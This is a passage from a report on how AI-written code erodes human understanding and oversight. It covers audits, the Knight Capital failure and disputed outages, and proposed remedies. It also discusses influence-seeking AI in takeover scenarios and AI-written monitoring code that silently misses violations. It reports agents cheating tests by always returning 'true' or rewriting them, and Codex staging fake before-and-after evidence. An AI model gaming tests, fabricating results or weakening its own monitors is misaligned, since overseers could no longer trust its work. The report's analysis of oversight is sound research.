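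### Testing people directly

Bodkin and colleagues' main proposal is a *comprehension audit*, in which independent experts choose a piece of work and call in its contributors at short notice. The contributors must explain, without using AI, what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect. The proposal is for AI companies' research, but other organisations could use the same kind of audit to estimate how much of their code anyone understands.

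A few audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.75^17) of finding at least one failure. Estimating the failure rate to within about ten percentage points might take close to 100 audits.

The audits also focus on what people understood when they approved the work. In the model's terms, they compare *c* with *g* but mostly miss what people have forgotten since. To estimate its understood share, a company would also have to pick old code that is still in use and question whoever is responsible for it now. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method has not been used in the real world.

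Wheeler's prediction about teams with a high truck factor but poor comprehension depends on a test of this kind. Wheeler expects these teams to take longer to repair new kinds of failure, to need help from more senior staff more often, and to fail more often on their first attempt at a fix. Wheeler would accept being wrong if the truck factor predicted these outcomes for AI-written systems as well as it did before AI.

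Nobody seems to have tested the prediction, and Wheeler says nobody can until there is a way to measure comprehension across a whole team. But a company could already test half of it without such a measure, by calculating truck factors for its AI-written systems and checking whether those with higher scores recover faster from failures. Wheeler doesn't say how well the truck factor predicted recovery speed before AI, so the company would also need to run the same check on its older records.

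## What overseers can no longer do when nobody understands a system

A company can lose track of how its code works and still use it for years without trouble. Not understanding the code weakens oversight only when someone has to check, correct, stop or replace it.

### Checking a system that its operators can't explain

Suppose a consumer regulator suspects that the shop's refund program underpays customers. An inspector would normally start by asking the people who built it which orders it refuses and why. If an agent wrote the program and nobody at the shop can answer, the inspector can still run it on past orders, read its logs, find out who approved each change, and have an AI system list the rules in the code.

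Running the program on past orders gives good evidence about common cases. If the inspector picks 300 orders at random and every refund is right, they can be 95% confident that the program gets fewer than 1% of such orders wrong. (At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct results in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%.) But a fault that affects one order in 100,000 has a 0.3% chance of appearing in the sample. Testing on past orders also can't show how the program would handle a situation that has never come up, such as the recall of a product sold years ago.

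The inspector may well find the 90-day limit and count the customers it affected. Establishing whether anyone chose it is much harder, which matters if the penalty depends on whether the shop acted deliberately. An AI system can suggest a plausible reason for the limit, but this is a guess if nobody recorded the real reason.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in factories and power stations. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is working, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The computer can consider more factors than its operator and decide faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

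That is a bit too pessimistic for most software. A plant operator has to judge the computer's decisions as it makes them, while an inspector can spend a week working out by hand what 300 customers should have received.

### Correcting a fault under pressure

Missing knowledge can do more harm when people have to repair a system that is still running. One of the best-documented cases happened long before AI wrote much code. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The details come from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the SEC, which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

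Knight's order router, SMARS, took a customer's order and sent it to exchanges as one or more smaller orders. An old feature called Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg would now send orders indefinitely if switched on, but nothing switched it on for seven years.

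In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated the old feature. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked. On the morning the scheme began, the failure unfolded in five steps:

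1. From 8:01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
2. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which began sending orders without stopping.
3. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from.
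4. While the system was still trading, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too.
5. By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades, an average of almost 19,000 each.

Undoing the latest change is usually sensible when a system fails just after an update. It backfired here because the old code was more dangerous than the new code. The SEC doesn't report what the team knew about Power Peg, but undoing the update makes sense only if they thought the old code was safe.

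Knight's failure also came from weak controls. According to the SEC, a second technician checking the servers could have prevented it. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's monitoring tool had no alarm and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic limit could have stopped the trading even if nobody at Knight knew about Power Peg, though the staff would still have needed to understand the code to repair it.

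A current AI agent might have done better than Knight's staff, since it could have compared all eight servers and read the old code within minutes. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) discusses a proposal to let agents respond to faults first and call a person only when they are stuck. He expects this to work in many cases, but he also expects that agents will one day try to repair an unfamiliar fault and make it worse. People will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, perhaps while the agents are still trying to help. This is a prediction, but Knight's staff also made a fault worse while trying to repair it, without any agents involved.

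### Few outages have a confirmed link to AI-written code

Several large outages in 2025 and 2026 prompted claims that AI-written code was to blame. The published causes mostly don't support this.

In the most disputed cases, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, had caused two outages at the company's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon's reply that there had been only one. It affected a single service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon blamed an employee's mistake in setting access permissions. Even if that is right, the permissions determined how much damage a tool could do, so the two explanations may be more compatible than they sound.

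In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site failed for some customers, more than 22,000 of whom reported problems. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that a briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned a "trend of incidents" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". A second Fortune article says somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied a report, repeated in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

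Amazon says an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had based on an outdated internal wiki. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to play down their role. Its account is still relevant to comprehension debt, because the engineer relied on the tool to know how the system worked. This can happen even when people write all the code.

Other large failures had more ordinary causes. According to *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026), the AWS disruption of October 2025 began with a timing fault in an automated system that manages internet addresses, and its published cause was not AI-written code. On 13 November 2026 US aviation authorities stopped all departures for several hours. *Why is Everything Breaking?* (Hanna and Muldowney) reports that officials eventually blamed newly installed fibre-optic cable.

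Microsoft's email and messaging services failed on the same day. According to Woodruff's *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026), a fix Microsoft released in July contained a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The fix had been in use worldwide for more than three months before it caused the outage. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the failure, and Woodruff takes this to mean that people wrote and reviewed the code in the traditional way. If so, the outage shows that human review can miss serious faults too.

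Outsiders can't rule out that AI-written code contributed to more of these failures. Breck-McKye (2026), in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, complains that companies don't disclose whether AI helped build the systems that broke. Microsoft's statement about agents, for instance, may not cover an engineer using AI to write the July fix. Most confirmed faults in AI-written code are small ones in public projects, like those Liu and colleagues traced.

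*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders surveyed said their organisation had had an incident linked to AI coding tools within six months. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code goes into use before their teams fully understand it. The survey was for Undo, which sells debugging tools, but an outside research firm, Coleman Parkes, carried it out (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026).

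The 81% figure would be weak evidence even from a neutral source. Suppose a large company has ten incidents in six months, AI writes 15% of its changes, and those changes are just as likely to fail as human ones. The chance that at least one of those incidents involves an AI-written change is 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%. The survey's result is about what one might expect if AI-written code were as reliable as human code.

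### Stopping a system that others have come to rely on

Switching off a program usually takes less knowledge than repairing it, as long as people know what will happen next. People often don't know this, because other systems may have come to depend on the program.

Suppose the refund program saves a list of each day's refunds. An accountant links a spreadsheet to the list. Later, another team's agent writes a script that uses the list to forecast cash, and someone else uses it to look for fraud. None of them has to ask the program's owner. Each new use increases the damage that stopping the program would do and makes that damage harder to predict.

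In an invented example, a program gains one new user every three months, and its owner has an 80% chance of hearing about each one. After three years it has 12 users, and the chance that the owner knows about all of them is 0.8^12, or about 7%. A company could lose the ability to stop a program safely in this way, even though each new connection seemed harmless. Agents could speed this up, since connecting two systems now takes a few minutes' work.

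Agents can also help undo it by searching the company's code for anything that reads the list. They would miss a script on somebody's laptop or a spreadsheet at another company. The owner could switch the program off for an hour and wait for complaints, but this wouldn't reveal a tax calculation that runs once a year.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down, and distinguished these from processes that people have to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A refund program is easy to shut down at first, but after years of new links to other systems it may be more like the aircraft, even though nobody decided to rely on it that much.

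Replacing a large system can be harder still. *In defense of not understanding your codebase*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, argues that such systems contain thousands of odd cases that nobody could reproduce from scratch, and that successful rewrites start by separating off one small piece of the old code at a time. A team therefore has to be able to change a system before it can replace it. Fable 5's redesign of the document editor Proof suggests that AI may be weakening this constraint.

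### From poor oversight to losing control

Some AI safety researchers fear that people could lose control of AI systems gradually, as they come to depend on systems they don't understand. Spreadsheets and code that nobody understands support parts of this argument, but other parts rest on unrelated assumptions.

Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process works by running it and seeing the results, so those who only watch a machine gradually lose the knowledge they need to take over. Emergencies make this worse because they demand more skill than normal operation. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills. The user of an agent-built program may start out like that later generation.

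This does not imply a permanent loss of control. Bainbridge was writing about accidents and suggested practical remedies, such as letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a more extreme outcome. In the first of its two stories, companies and governments use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or a fall in reported crime, but these measures stop matching what people want. At first people notice and correct the mismatch, but eventually the systems become too complex for people to reason about, and they have to rely on more AI to make the corrections.

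Illegible artifacts matter at that last step. If a police force can't explain how its software counts crimes, it will struggle to tell whether a reported fall in crime is real. The rest of the story also assumes that AI is much better at pursuing measurable goals than at helping people with ones that are hard to measure, and that competition discourages institutions from slowing down. Christiano expects countries that do slow down to fall behind economically and militarily.

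In the second story, training produces AI systems that seek influence. They behave well at first because that is a good way to gain influence, and stop once people can no longer recover from a widespread failure. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Unread code isn't evidence that it would, since a spreadsheet or a refund program doesn't seek influence, no matter how poorly people understand it. But hidden dependence could make it harder to notice society nearing the point where it couldn't recover.

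Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover or single breakthrough in AI. One reason they give is that these institutions serve people's interests partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and AI could remove that need. This could happen even if people understood every line of code. For example, workers replaced by software wouldn't regain bargaining power by being able to read it.

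*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual scenarios for all assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalled for a few years, people would have time to study the code they already had.

Comprehension debt could contribute to a loss of control by making people slower to notice a problem and less able to respond. But it doesn't explain why AI systems would act against people's interests or why institutions would stop needing people.

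### When AI writes the code that monitors AI

The connection is closest at the companies that develop AI, because they use software to study and monitor their own models. Anthropic and Google report that AI already writes most of their new code. In *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, Merz (2026) says that AI generated at least 90% of his code in his last months at Meta, and that 90% was the minimum for a decent performance rating. This is one former employee's account, and he worked on web software.

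These figures don't show how much research or monitoring code AI writes, or how much of it people read. But if the shares are similar, much of what these companies know about their models comes from software that the models wrote.

Suppose a company uses a program to search its agents' activity records for rule violations. An agent wrote the program, which silently skips any record it can't read. Each morning's report lists no violations, even if the skipped records contain some. The fault could easily be an accident, since both GitClear and Liu and colleagues found that AI-written code often hides errors. The company could test the program by planting a fake violation, but the test would reveal this fault only if the violation was in a record the program couldn't read. Bainbridge asked a similar question about factories: "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly"?

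A check can fail when it depends on the person it is meant to check. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, describe how John Rusnak, a currency trader at the American bank Allfirst, hid losses that reached $691 million. The bank calculated each trader's risk every day, and its back-office staff were supposed to gather the data independently. Rusnak persuaded them to take the data from his own computer, where he had altered it, so the bank's risk figures were worthless.

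A company that has a model write its own monitoring software could have a similar weakness. Rusnak's deception was deliberate, and there is no evidence in the published figures that AI models are doing anything similar. But flaws, deliberate or accidental, are harder to find in code nobody has read. Monitoring code is a small part of what these companies produce, so they could have people read all of it even if they can't read everything else.

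### The objection that nobody ever understood the whole system

Many engineers would reply that people have always overseen systems they don't fully understand. In an earlier post, *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026), Hochstein quotes the MIT engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli, who heard a speaker complain that fewer than 20% of Americans knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli began to wonder whether anyone did. Fully understanding it would include knowing how the network routes calls and removes echoes, how satellites relay signals, what repair crews do and how the phone companies finance it all. Hochstein concludes that AI will leave us understanding even less of our systems, but that we have lived with partial knowledge for a long time.

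Goedecke argues that partial understanding is the best anyone can achieve in a large codebase, and that understanding is one goal among many. Companies already give up some of it whenever they add a legally required feature or let staff change jobs. In another essay, *Nobody knows how large software products work*, Goedecke says that big technology companies often have only a handful of people who can answer simple questions about their products, such as whether a certain type of user can access a feature. Sometimes "there are zero people" who can, and somebody has to investigate.

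Naur thought that if a program's makers had all left, a new team should discard it and write their own. Goedecke, who has taken over several abandoned codebases and learned to work with them, calls this "dead wrong". Goedecke's method is to trace one task through the code from start to finish, then slowly branch out and make careful changes.

People also have ways to oversee things without understanding them. Programmers trust compilers whose code they have never read, because extensive tests and years of use have shown that the compilers work. An airline can install an engine that nobody there could design, if it meets a detailed specification. Shareholders can't follow everything a company's directors do, but they can demand accounts and replace the directors. On this view, people can judge AI-written code by its results too.

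Simon Wardley, who writes about technology strategy, gives the best reply in a comment on Hochstein's post. An executive who never looks at code relies on a chain of people who do, so somebody in the chain still understands it. Wardley writes that with AI-generated code "the delegation has extended to comprehension", so there may be nobody in the chain who understands it.

Another comment describes a team of programmers who were building an early digital telephone switch in 1977 and couldn't work out how it should communicate with decades of older equipment. The company lent them a veteran engineer called George. They went to his office all day to ask what would happen next in some odd combination of signals, and he would think for a bit or look it up in one of his binders. Nobody understood the whole telephone network, but the programmers could find someone who understood the part they needed.

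So a fairer test for AI-built systems is whether a company could find someone who understands each important part. Goedecke's experience shows that ordinary software sometimes fails this test, and that people can recover the missing understanding. How long that takes matters a great deal. An engineer who needs two weeks to learn the program is good enough if a regulator gives the shop three months to change its refund rules, but would have been too slow to help Knight Capital.

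AI could shorten that time. Goedecke thinks language models make it harder to build a detailed understanding of a program but quicker to get a partial one, which may be enough for many repairs. But a company can revive an occasional abandoned codebase because most of its engineers aren't busy reviving others. If the share of its code that someone understands fell as low as in the simple model above, the company might have far more code to relearn than its engineers could handle.

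The objection is largely right about whole systems and probably about most individual parts, but it is weakest for parts that can do great harm before anyone has time to learn how they work. Even aircraft, which engineers test and document extensively, are only partly reassuring. Hochstein lists the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes among disasters in which a complex control system behaved in ways people hadn't expected.

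### What the law requires

Existing laws seldom require anyone to understand how an artifact works. They mostly require companies to have controls and to document them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to describing human oversight as this report uses the term. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as ones that screen job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's "relevant capacities and limitations", notice when something is wrong, override a decision and stop the system. An overseer therefore has to know what the system can and can't do, but doesn't have to be able to explain its code.

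Article 14 also won't apply to most AI-built artifacts. The refund program follows fixed rules, so it is probably ordinary software under the Act even though an AI system wrote it, and refunds aren't on the list of high-risk uses. For high-risk systems, a separate part of the Act requires developers to document the general logic and the reasons for the main design choices, which is closer to requiring understanding. But a company could have AI write the document afterwards, and a regulator might not be able to tell a real reason from an invented one.

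Spreadsheets come under American rules on financial reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, makes senior executives assess whether their company's controls over its financial reports are effective. An outside auditor then assesses the executives' judgement. Panko and Ordway explain that a company can't call its controls effective if even one weakness creates more than a remote chance of a major error in the accounts. The usual threshold for a major error was 5% of revenue. Regulators have since replaced the auditing standard that Panko and Ordway describe, but executives must still assess their company's controls.

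An illegible spreadsheet could pass such an assessment if the company tested it thoroughly and controlled who could change it. But when Panko polled about 800 finance professionals during a webcast in 2005, 88% said their firm used spreadsheets that were important to its financial reports, and only 16% said it tested nearly all of them. Panko and Ordway think most respondents counted "looking over the spreadsheet" as testing.

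Knight Capital was subject to a stricter SEC rule. Brokers with direct access to the market had to keep a written description of their risk controls and review the controls regularly, and their chief executives had to certify each year that the controls complied. Knight's description was incomplete and partly wrong, so staff spent considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate anything. Because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

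SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, the first under this rule. The SEC faulted Knight for weak controls, poor records and inadequate reviews, but did not suggest that someone should have been able to explain all of SMARS. Knight's reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. An automatic limit on the firm's total trading would have contained a fault that nobody had foreseen, whereas retesting Power Peg would have required someone to remember that it was there.

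## Ways to keep understanding, and ways to do without it

Organisations that depend on AI-built spreadsheets, scripts and codebases can protect themselves by spending time making sure that somebody understands them, or by relying on tests, proofs and monitoring that work even if nobody does. An automatic trading limit at Knight Capital, for example, would have worked even if nobody understood the code.

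### Asking people to explain the code

A *comprehension gate* is a rule that nobody may merge AI-written code until they can explain it. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and similar sources, and found programmers recommending such gates. In one version, the coding agent quizzes developers about new code and blocks the commit until they can explain it.

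Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, gave 78 novices up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses. One group worked without AI, another used Claude freely, and a third used Claude with a gate. Whenever people in the gated group tried to add AI-written code, a window appeared where they had to explain how the code worked and how it handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the program keeps track of. A model from a different company graded each answer, accepting explanations of cause and effect and responding to weaker ones with guiding questions.

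Sankaranarayanan then switched off everyone's AI and planted a fault. The application no longer waited for the database to confirm an enrolment, so a course could appear on a student's list and vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Score for working features | 65% | 92% | 89% |
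| Repaired the fault | 69% | 23% | 62% |

The gate added about 16 minutes and more than doubled the share of people who could repair their own program. The difference between the two AI groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but with 26 people in each group, its true size could be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points.

The benefit may be narrower than it looks, though. The gate's questions repeatedly covered state updates, and the planted fault was in how the program handled them. Of the gate users who fixed it, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. A harder test would plant a fault in something the questions had never covered, and would take place weeks later instead of in the same session.

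People may also try to get around a gate. At first, 72% of its users found it annoying, and most of the rejected explanations just repeated the prompt or the names in the code. An engineer with ten changes waiting could ask another AI system to write the explanations, and the company would then have a record that someone understood the changes when nobody did. A colleague who asks a follow-up question in person is harder to fool, but that takes up two people's time.

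### Whether AI's explanations help

AI can also explain code to people. This would reduce comprehension debt with little effort if people gained lasting understanding, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students each read six short Java programs, three of them with help from Google's Gemini. Every few seconds, a small motor buzzed on the student's arm or shoulder, and the student pressed a button in response. People respond more slowly when they are thinking hard, and the students responded 11.2% more slowly when they used Gemini. They rated the work as equally demanding with or without it, so they didn't notice the extra effort. They scored no better on a quiz about the programs when they had Gemini's help, but most scores were so close to full marks that the quiz could hardly have shown an improvement.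 Some students read Gemini's explanation instead of the code.

Explanations can make people feel they understand more than they do. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) gave 85 people two learning tasks. Those who used an ordinary AI chat felt they understood the material well but learned the least. A version that gave guided hints produced the largest gains.

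*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that the more convincing an explanation was, the worse people became at spotting wrong answers. When people rated how well explanations showed how the AI had reached its answer, they gave the highest ratings to ones that a model had produced independently of that reasoning.

But explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the American law school entrance exam. People who saw the AI's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only the answers.

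The difference may be because an exam question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. If so, AI should be more useful for explaining what code does than why it does it. If an agent says the refund program ignores orders older than 90 days, the shop can check by entering an old order. But the shop can't use the code to check the agent's claim that the limit exists for legal reasons.

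How a tool presents its explanations also matters. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment in which programmers answered 90.2% of questions correctly when short explanations appeared beside newly generated code, compared with 65.0% when they used an ordinary chatbot in the editor.

That was an immediate effect, and it seems to be unknown whether it lasts. The closest evidence is about writing code with AI rather than reading explanations. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had used AI remembered less of their own program straight afterwards than students who hadn't, and the gap was the same 48 hours later. By then, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall a single line, compared with 4% of the others.

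Storey warns teams against letting AI write the documentation as well as the code, because a well-documented system looks as if somebody understands it. A programmer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues considers generated explanations a useful starting point but "not a substitute for the team deciding what it believes".

### A map of the project

Another approach is to keep a picture of the whole program in view while the agent works. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that displays a project as a diagram of up to eight boxes. Each box stands for something the software does, and arrows show how the parts work together. A box blinks while the agent works on that part and stays highlighted after a change.

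In a randomized experiment, 16 developers used the same coding agent either with or without the diagram. Each developer added three features, one of which built on another, to a program that turns plain text into web pages. Everyone finished every feature on time, and all the tests passed.

The developers then answered questions about the features they had just added. They could still look through the project but couldn't ask the agent anything new. The typical score was 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it, so the diagram had no clear benefit overall. Both scores were strikingly low, only about a third of the marks, even though the developers were experienced users of coding agents, had delivered three working features and had the code open.

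The diagram may have changed what people learned. Each group earned 44 points in total, but the diagram group earned 37 of them for explaining how parts of the program were related, compared with 27 for the other group. The group without the diagram did better at finding exact places in the code. Knowing the relationships is probably more valuable, since anyone can search for a location. Developers without the diagram also took about four and a half minutes longer on the later features than on the first, while those with it hardly slowed down. Chou and colleagues hadn't planned to compare speeds and treat the result as something to test in a larger study.

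Seeing more of the agent's work didn't make people check it. All eight developers with the diagram admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. They had little reason to check, because the tests were visible and passing, and people in both groups had simply pasted the task description into the chat.

### Owners, smaller changes and written reasons

Most other advice on keeping people informed is untested. Tavantzis and colleagues collected programmers' recommendations from sources that discuss cognitive debt, so people who don't see a problem are probably under-represented. Some of the advice is still sensible, but some conflicts with other evidence.

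A common suggestion is to make a named person responsible for each part of a system. One programmer says logins, payments, data deletion and database changes need especially strong human ownership. Listing an owner in a file achieves little unless that person can explain what the part is for, what depends on it and how to switch it off safely. Having their name in the Git records doesn't prove that they understand the code. Others recommend rotating owners to spread this knowledge, but each new owner needs time to learn the part. A deputy for each important part might be a reasonable compromise.

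SQLite, a widely used database program, has a much stricter rule. According to instructions quoted by Willison, the project "does not accept agentic code". Its developers will look at a good outside proposal as a proof of concept, then write the change themselves. This guarantees that somebody has worked through every line, but the developers lose most of the time an agent could save them.

Smaller changes are easier to review, but splitting up the work doesn't reduce the amount of reading. At 300 lines an hour, 6,000 lines take 20 hours to read, whether they arrive in three pull requests or 60. One programmer's personal rule is never to generate more code than they can review in a sitting, which limits the total as well as the size of each change.

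Another suggestion is for the agent to propose code and the developer to type it in, building understanding through "muscle memory". This probably doesn't work, since Shen and Tamkin found that people who copied code by hand learned about as little as those who pasted it.

Recording the reasons for a decision probably gives the most benefit for the effort. From a one-line note that the legal department asked for the 90-day limit, with a date and a name, people could have learned why the refund program had that limit, which they could not learn by reading the program. Someone who knows the reason has to supply the note when the decision is made.

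Several programmers also propose regular audits. One suggests checking every quarter whether two engineers can explain each of the files that change most often. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against tying the results to individual performance, because people would then hide what they don't understand.

### Inspecting the spreadsheets that matter

Team inspection has better evidence behind it than most of these measures. The main method in *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (Rittweger and Langan, 2010) is to inspect every formula cell, as software inspectors examine every line of code. The paper cites research on software in which one person caught 50% to 60% of errors and a team caught up to 80%. Rittweger and Langan know of no evidence that checking whether a spreadsheet looks reasonable reduces errors.

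An organisation can't inspect everything this way, so it needs an inventory of the spreadsheets that could cause serious harm. For each one, the inventory might list the owner, the purpose, what depends on it and the date of the last inspection. If 50 of the two university offices' 39,000 spreadsheets were critical and three people spent a day on each, inspecting them would take 150 person-days.

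Ownership matters here too, because even people who build spreadsheets lose track of how they work. Rittweger and Langan describe a study in which ten people walked an interviewer through spreadsheets they had made and had trouble explaining parts of them. The owner of a workbook built by an AI agent starts out knowing less about it than those people knew about theirs.

People often ignore spreadsheet rules. In a 1992 survey of 107 managers of company computer systems, 15% had rules requiring an audit of software that staff built for themselves, and another 34% had guidelines. Where rules or guidelines existed, staff followed them fully 10% of the time and ignored them completely 41% of the time. The survey is old, but the reasons for skipping an audit have hardly changed. An AI system could at least check every workbook on the list first, leaving people fewer cells to judge.

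### Companies that choose not to read their code

Some teams have decided that keeping up with the code is the wrong goal. The clearest example is StrongDM, a security software company. McCarthy (2026), its chief technology officer, lists its AI team's two rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. People may not write any of the code, and "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents cheated. An agent can pass a test by writing a function that always returns "true", or by rewriting the test to match its code. The team therefore switched to what it calls *scenarios*, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and it often keeps them outside the codebase. A scenario might describe an employee who leaves and loses access to every system within a minute. A model judges the results, and the team measures the share of runs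 that would probably satisfy the user.

StrongDM's software works with other companies' products, such as Slack and Google Docs, so the agents also built imitations of those products. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real products.

This is a serious attempt to replace reading with something better, but McCarthy doesn't report how often the software fails, and a single score can hide the failures that matter most. If 99% of runs satisfy the user, the other 1% could be a few slow pages or a stranger getting into a company's files. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that existing regulation is not ready for software built this way. The approach is also expensive, as McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or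 $240,000 over 240 working days.

A team at OpenAI went almost as far. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, used the company's agent Codex to build a product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. Lopopolo writes that humans "may review pull requests, but aren't required to."

The engineers focused on rules a computer can enforce, such as limits on file length and on which parts of the program may depend on which others. At first they also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Now agents look for violations in the background and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

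This team understood more of its program than the lack of review suggests. The engineers chose the program's structure, and the project's files include its plans and a log of decisions. They gave up knowledge of individual lines but kept much of what Storey calls intent. Lopopolo admits that nobody yet knows whether such a codebase will stay coherent over years. The product was a trial version for users inside OpenAI and a few outside testers, so mistakes had fairly small consequences.

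A response also titled *Harness Engineering*, on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, argues that automated checks should direct people's attention to where it matters most, not necessarily remove the need for it.

The programmer Dan Luu gives the best argument for shipping code without review in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a small company that designed processors and didn't review code by default. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Most of these were *fuzz tests*, in which a program generates huge numbers of varied inputs and checks that nothing goes wrong. Customers found fewer than one significant bug a year. Luu thinks typical software companies, which rely on review and call it too risky to stop, ship bugs perhaps a thousand times as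 often.

Willison (2026) similarly writes that "eyeballing every line of code has never been the most effective way" to check a change. The inspection experiments support this, since even careful readers missed many errors.

Centaur is a better precedent for skipping review than for AI-written code. Its designers wrote the code themselves, so at least one person understood each part. Half the technical staff worked on testing full-time, and Luu estimates that testing took 55% of the company's effort. Processors also have unusually precise specifications. Luu replies that the same kind of testing has worked on every type of software he has tried it on, which answers the objection about specifications better than the other two.

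Luu also acknowledges that the method still depends on people. He finds that the tests AI models write by default are poor, and he has not found a way for agents to keep improving them without outside feedback. A team that doesn't read code also has to know which evidence its agents could have made up. When Luu asked Codex to find the change that had caused a bug, it produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it, but it had staged both results in an artificial browser.

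### When every test passes

A hypothetical payroll program shows a kind of error that tests can't catch. A company pays its staff every two weeks, and the specification it gives the agent requires time and a half for hours above 80 in each pay period. Under local law, overtime starts after 40 hours in each week. Whoever wrote the specification thought the two rules were the same.

For someone who earns $20 an hour, each hour of overtime adds an extra $10. If the person works *a* hours in the first week and *b* in the second, the program pays:

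20 × (*a* + *b*) + 10 × max(0, *a* + *b* − 80)

The law requires:

20 × (*a* + *b*) + 10 × [max(0, *a* − 40) + max(0, *b* − 40)]

| First week | Second week | Program pays | Law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 40 hours | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 30 hours | 35 hours | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| 45 hours | 45 hours | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| 50 hours | 30 hours | $1,600 | $1,700 |

The rules differ only when one week is above 40 hours and the other is below. Even then, the agent's tests pass, because the agent works out the expected answers from the specification. Writing more tests this way would not reveal the fault. StrongDM's scenarios would catch it only if somebody thought to describe such a fortnight and knew the right pay. A second agent that rebuilt the program from the same specification would repeat the mistake.

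To prevent this, someone has to know how overtime law works and that some employees have uneven weeks, and then ask what the program does with 50 hours followed by 30. A payroll clerk could try that case in a minute without reading the code. A current AI model might also find the conflict with the law, especially if asked to look for one. It would be much less likely to account for an unwritten agreement with the night staff.

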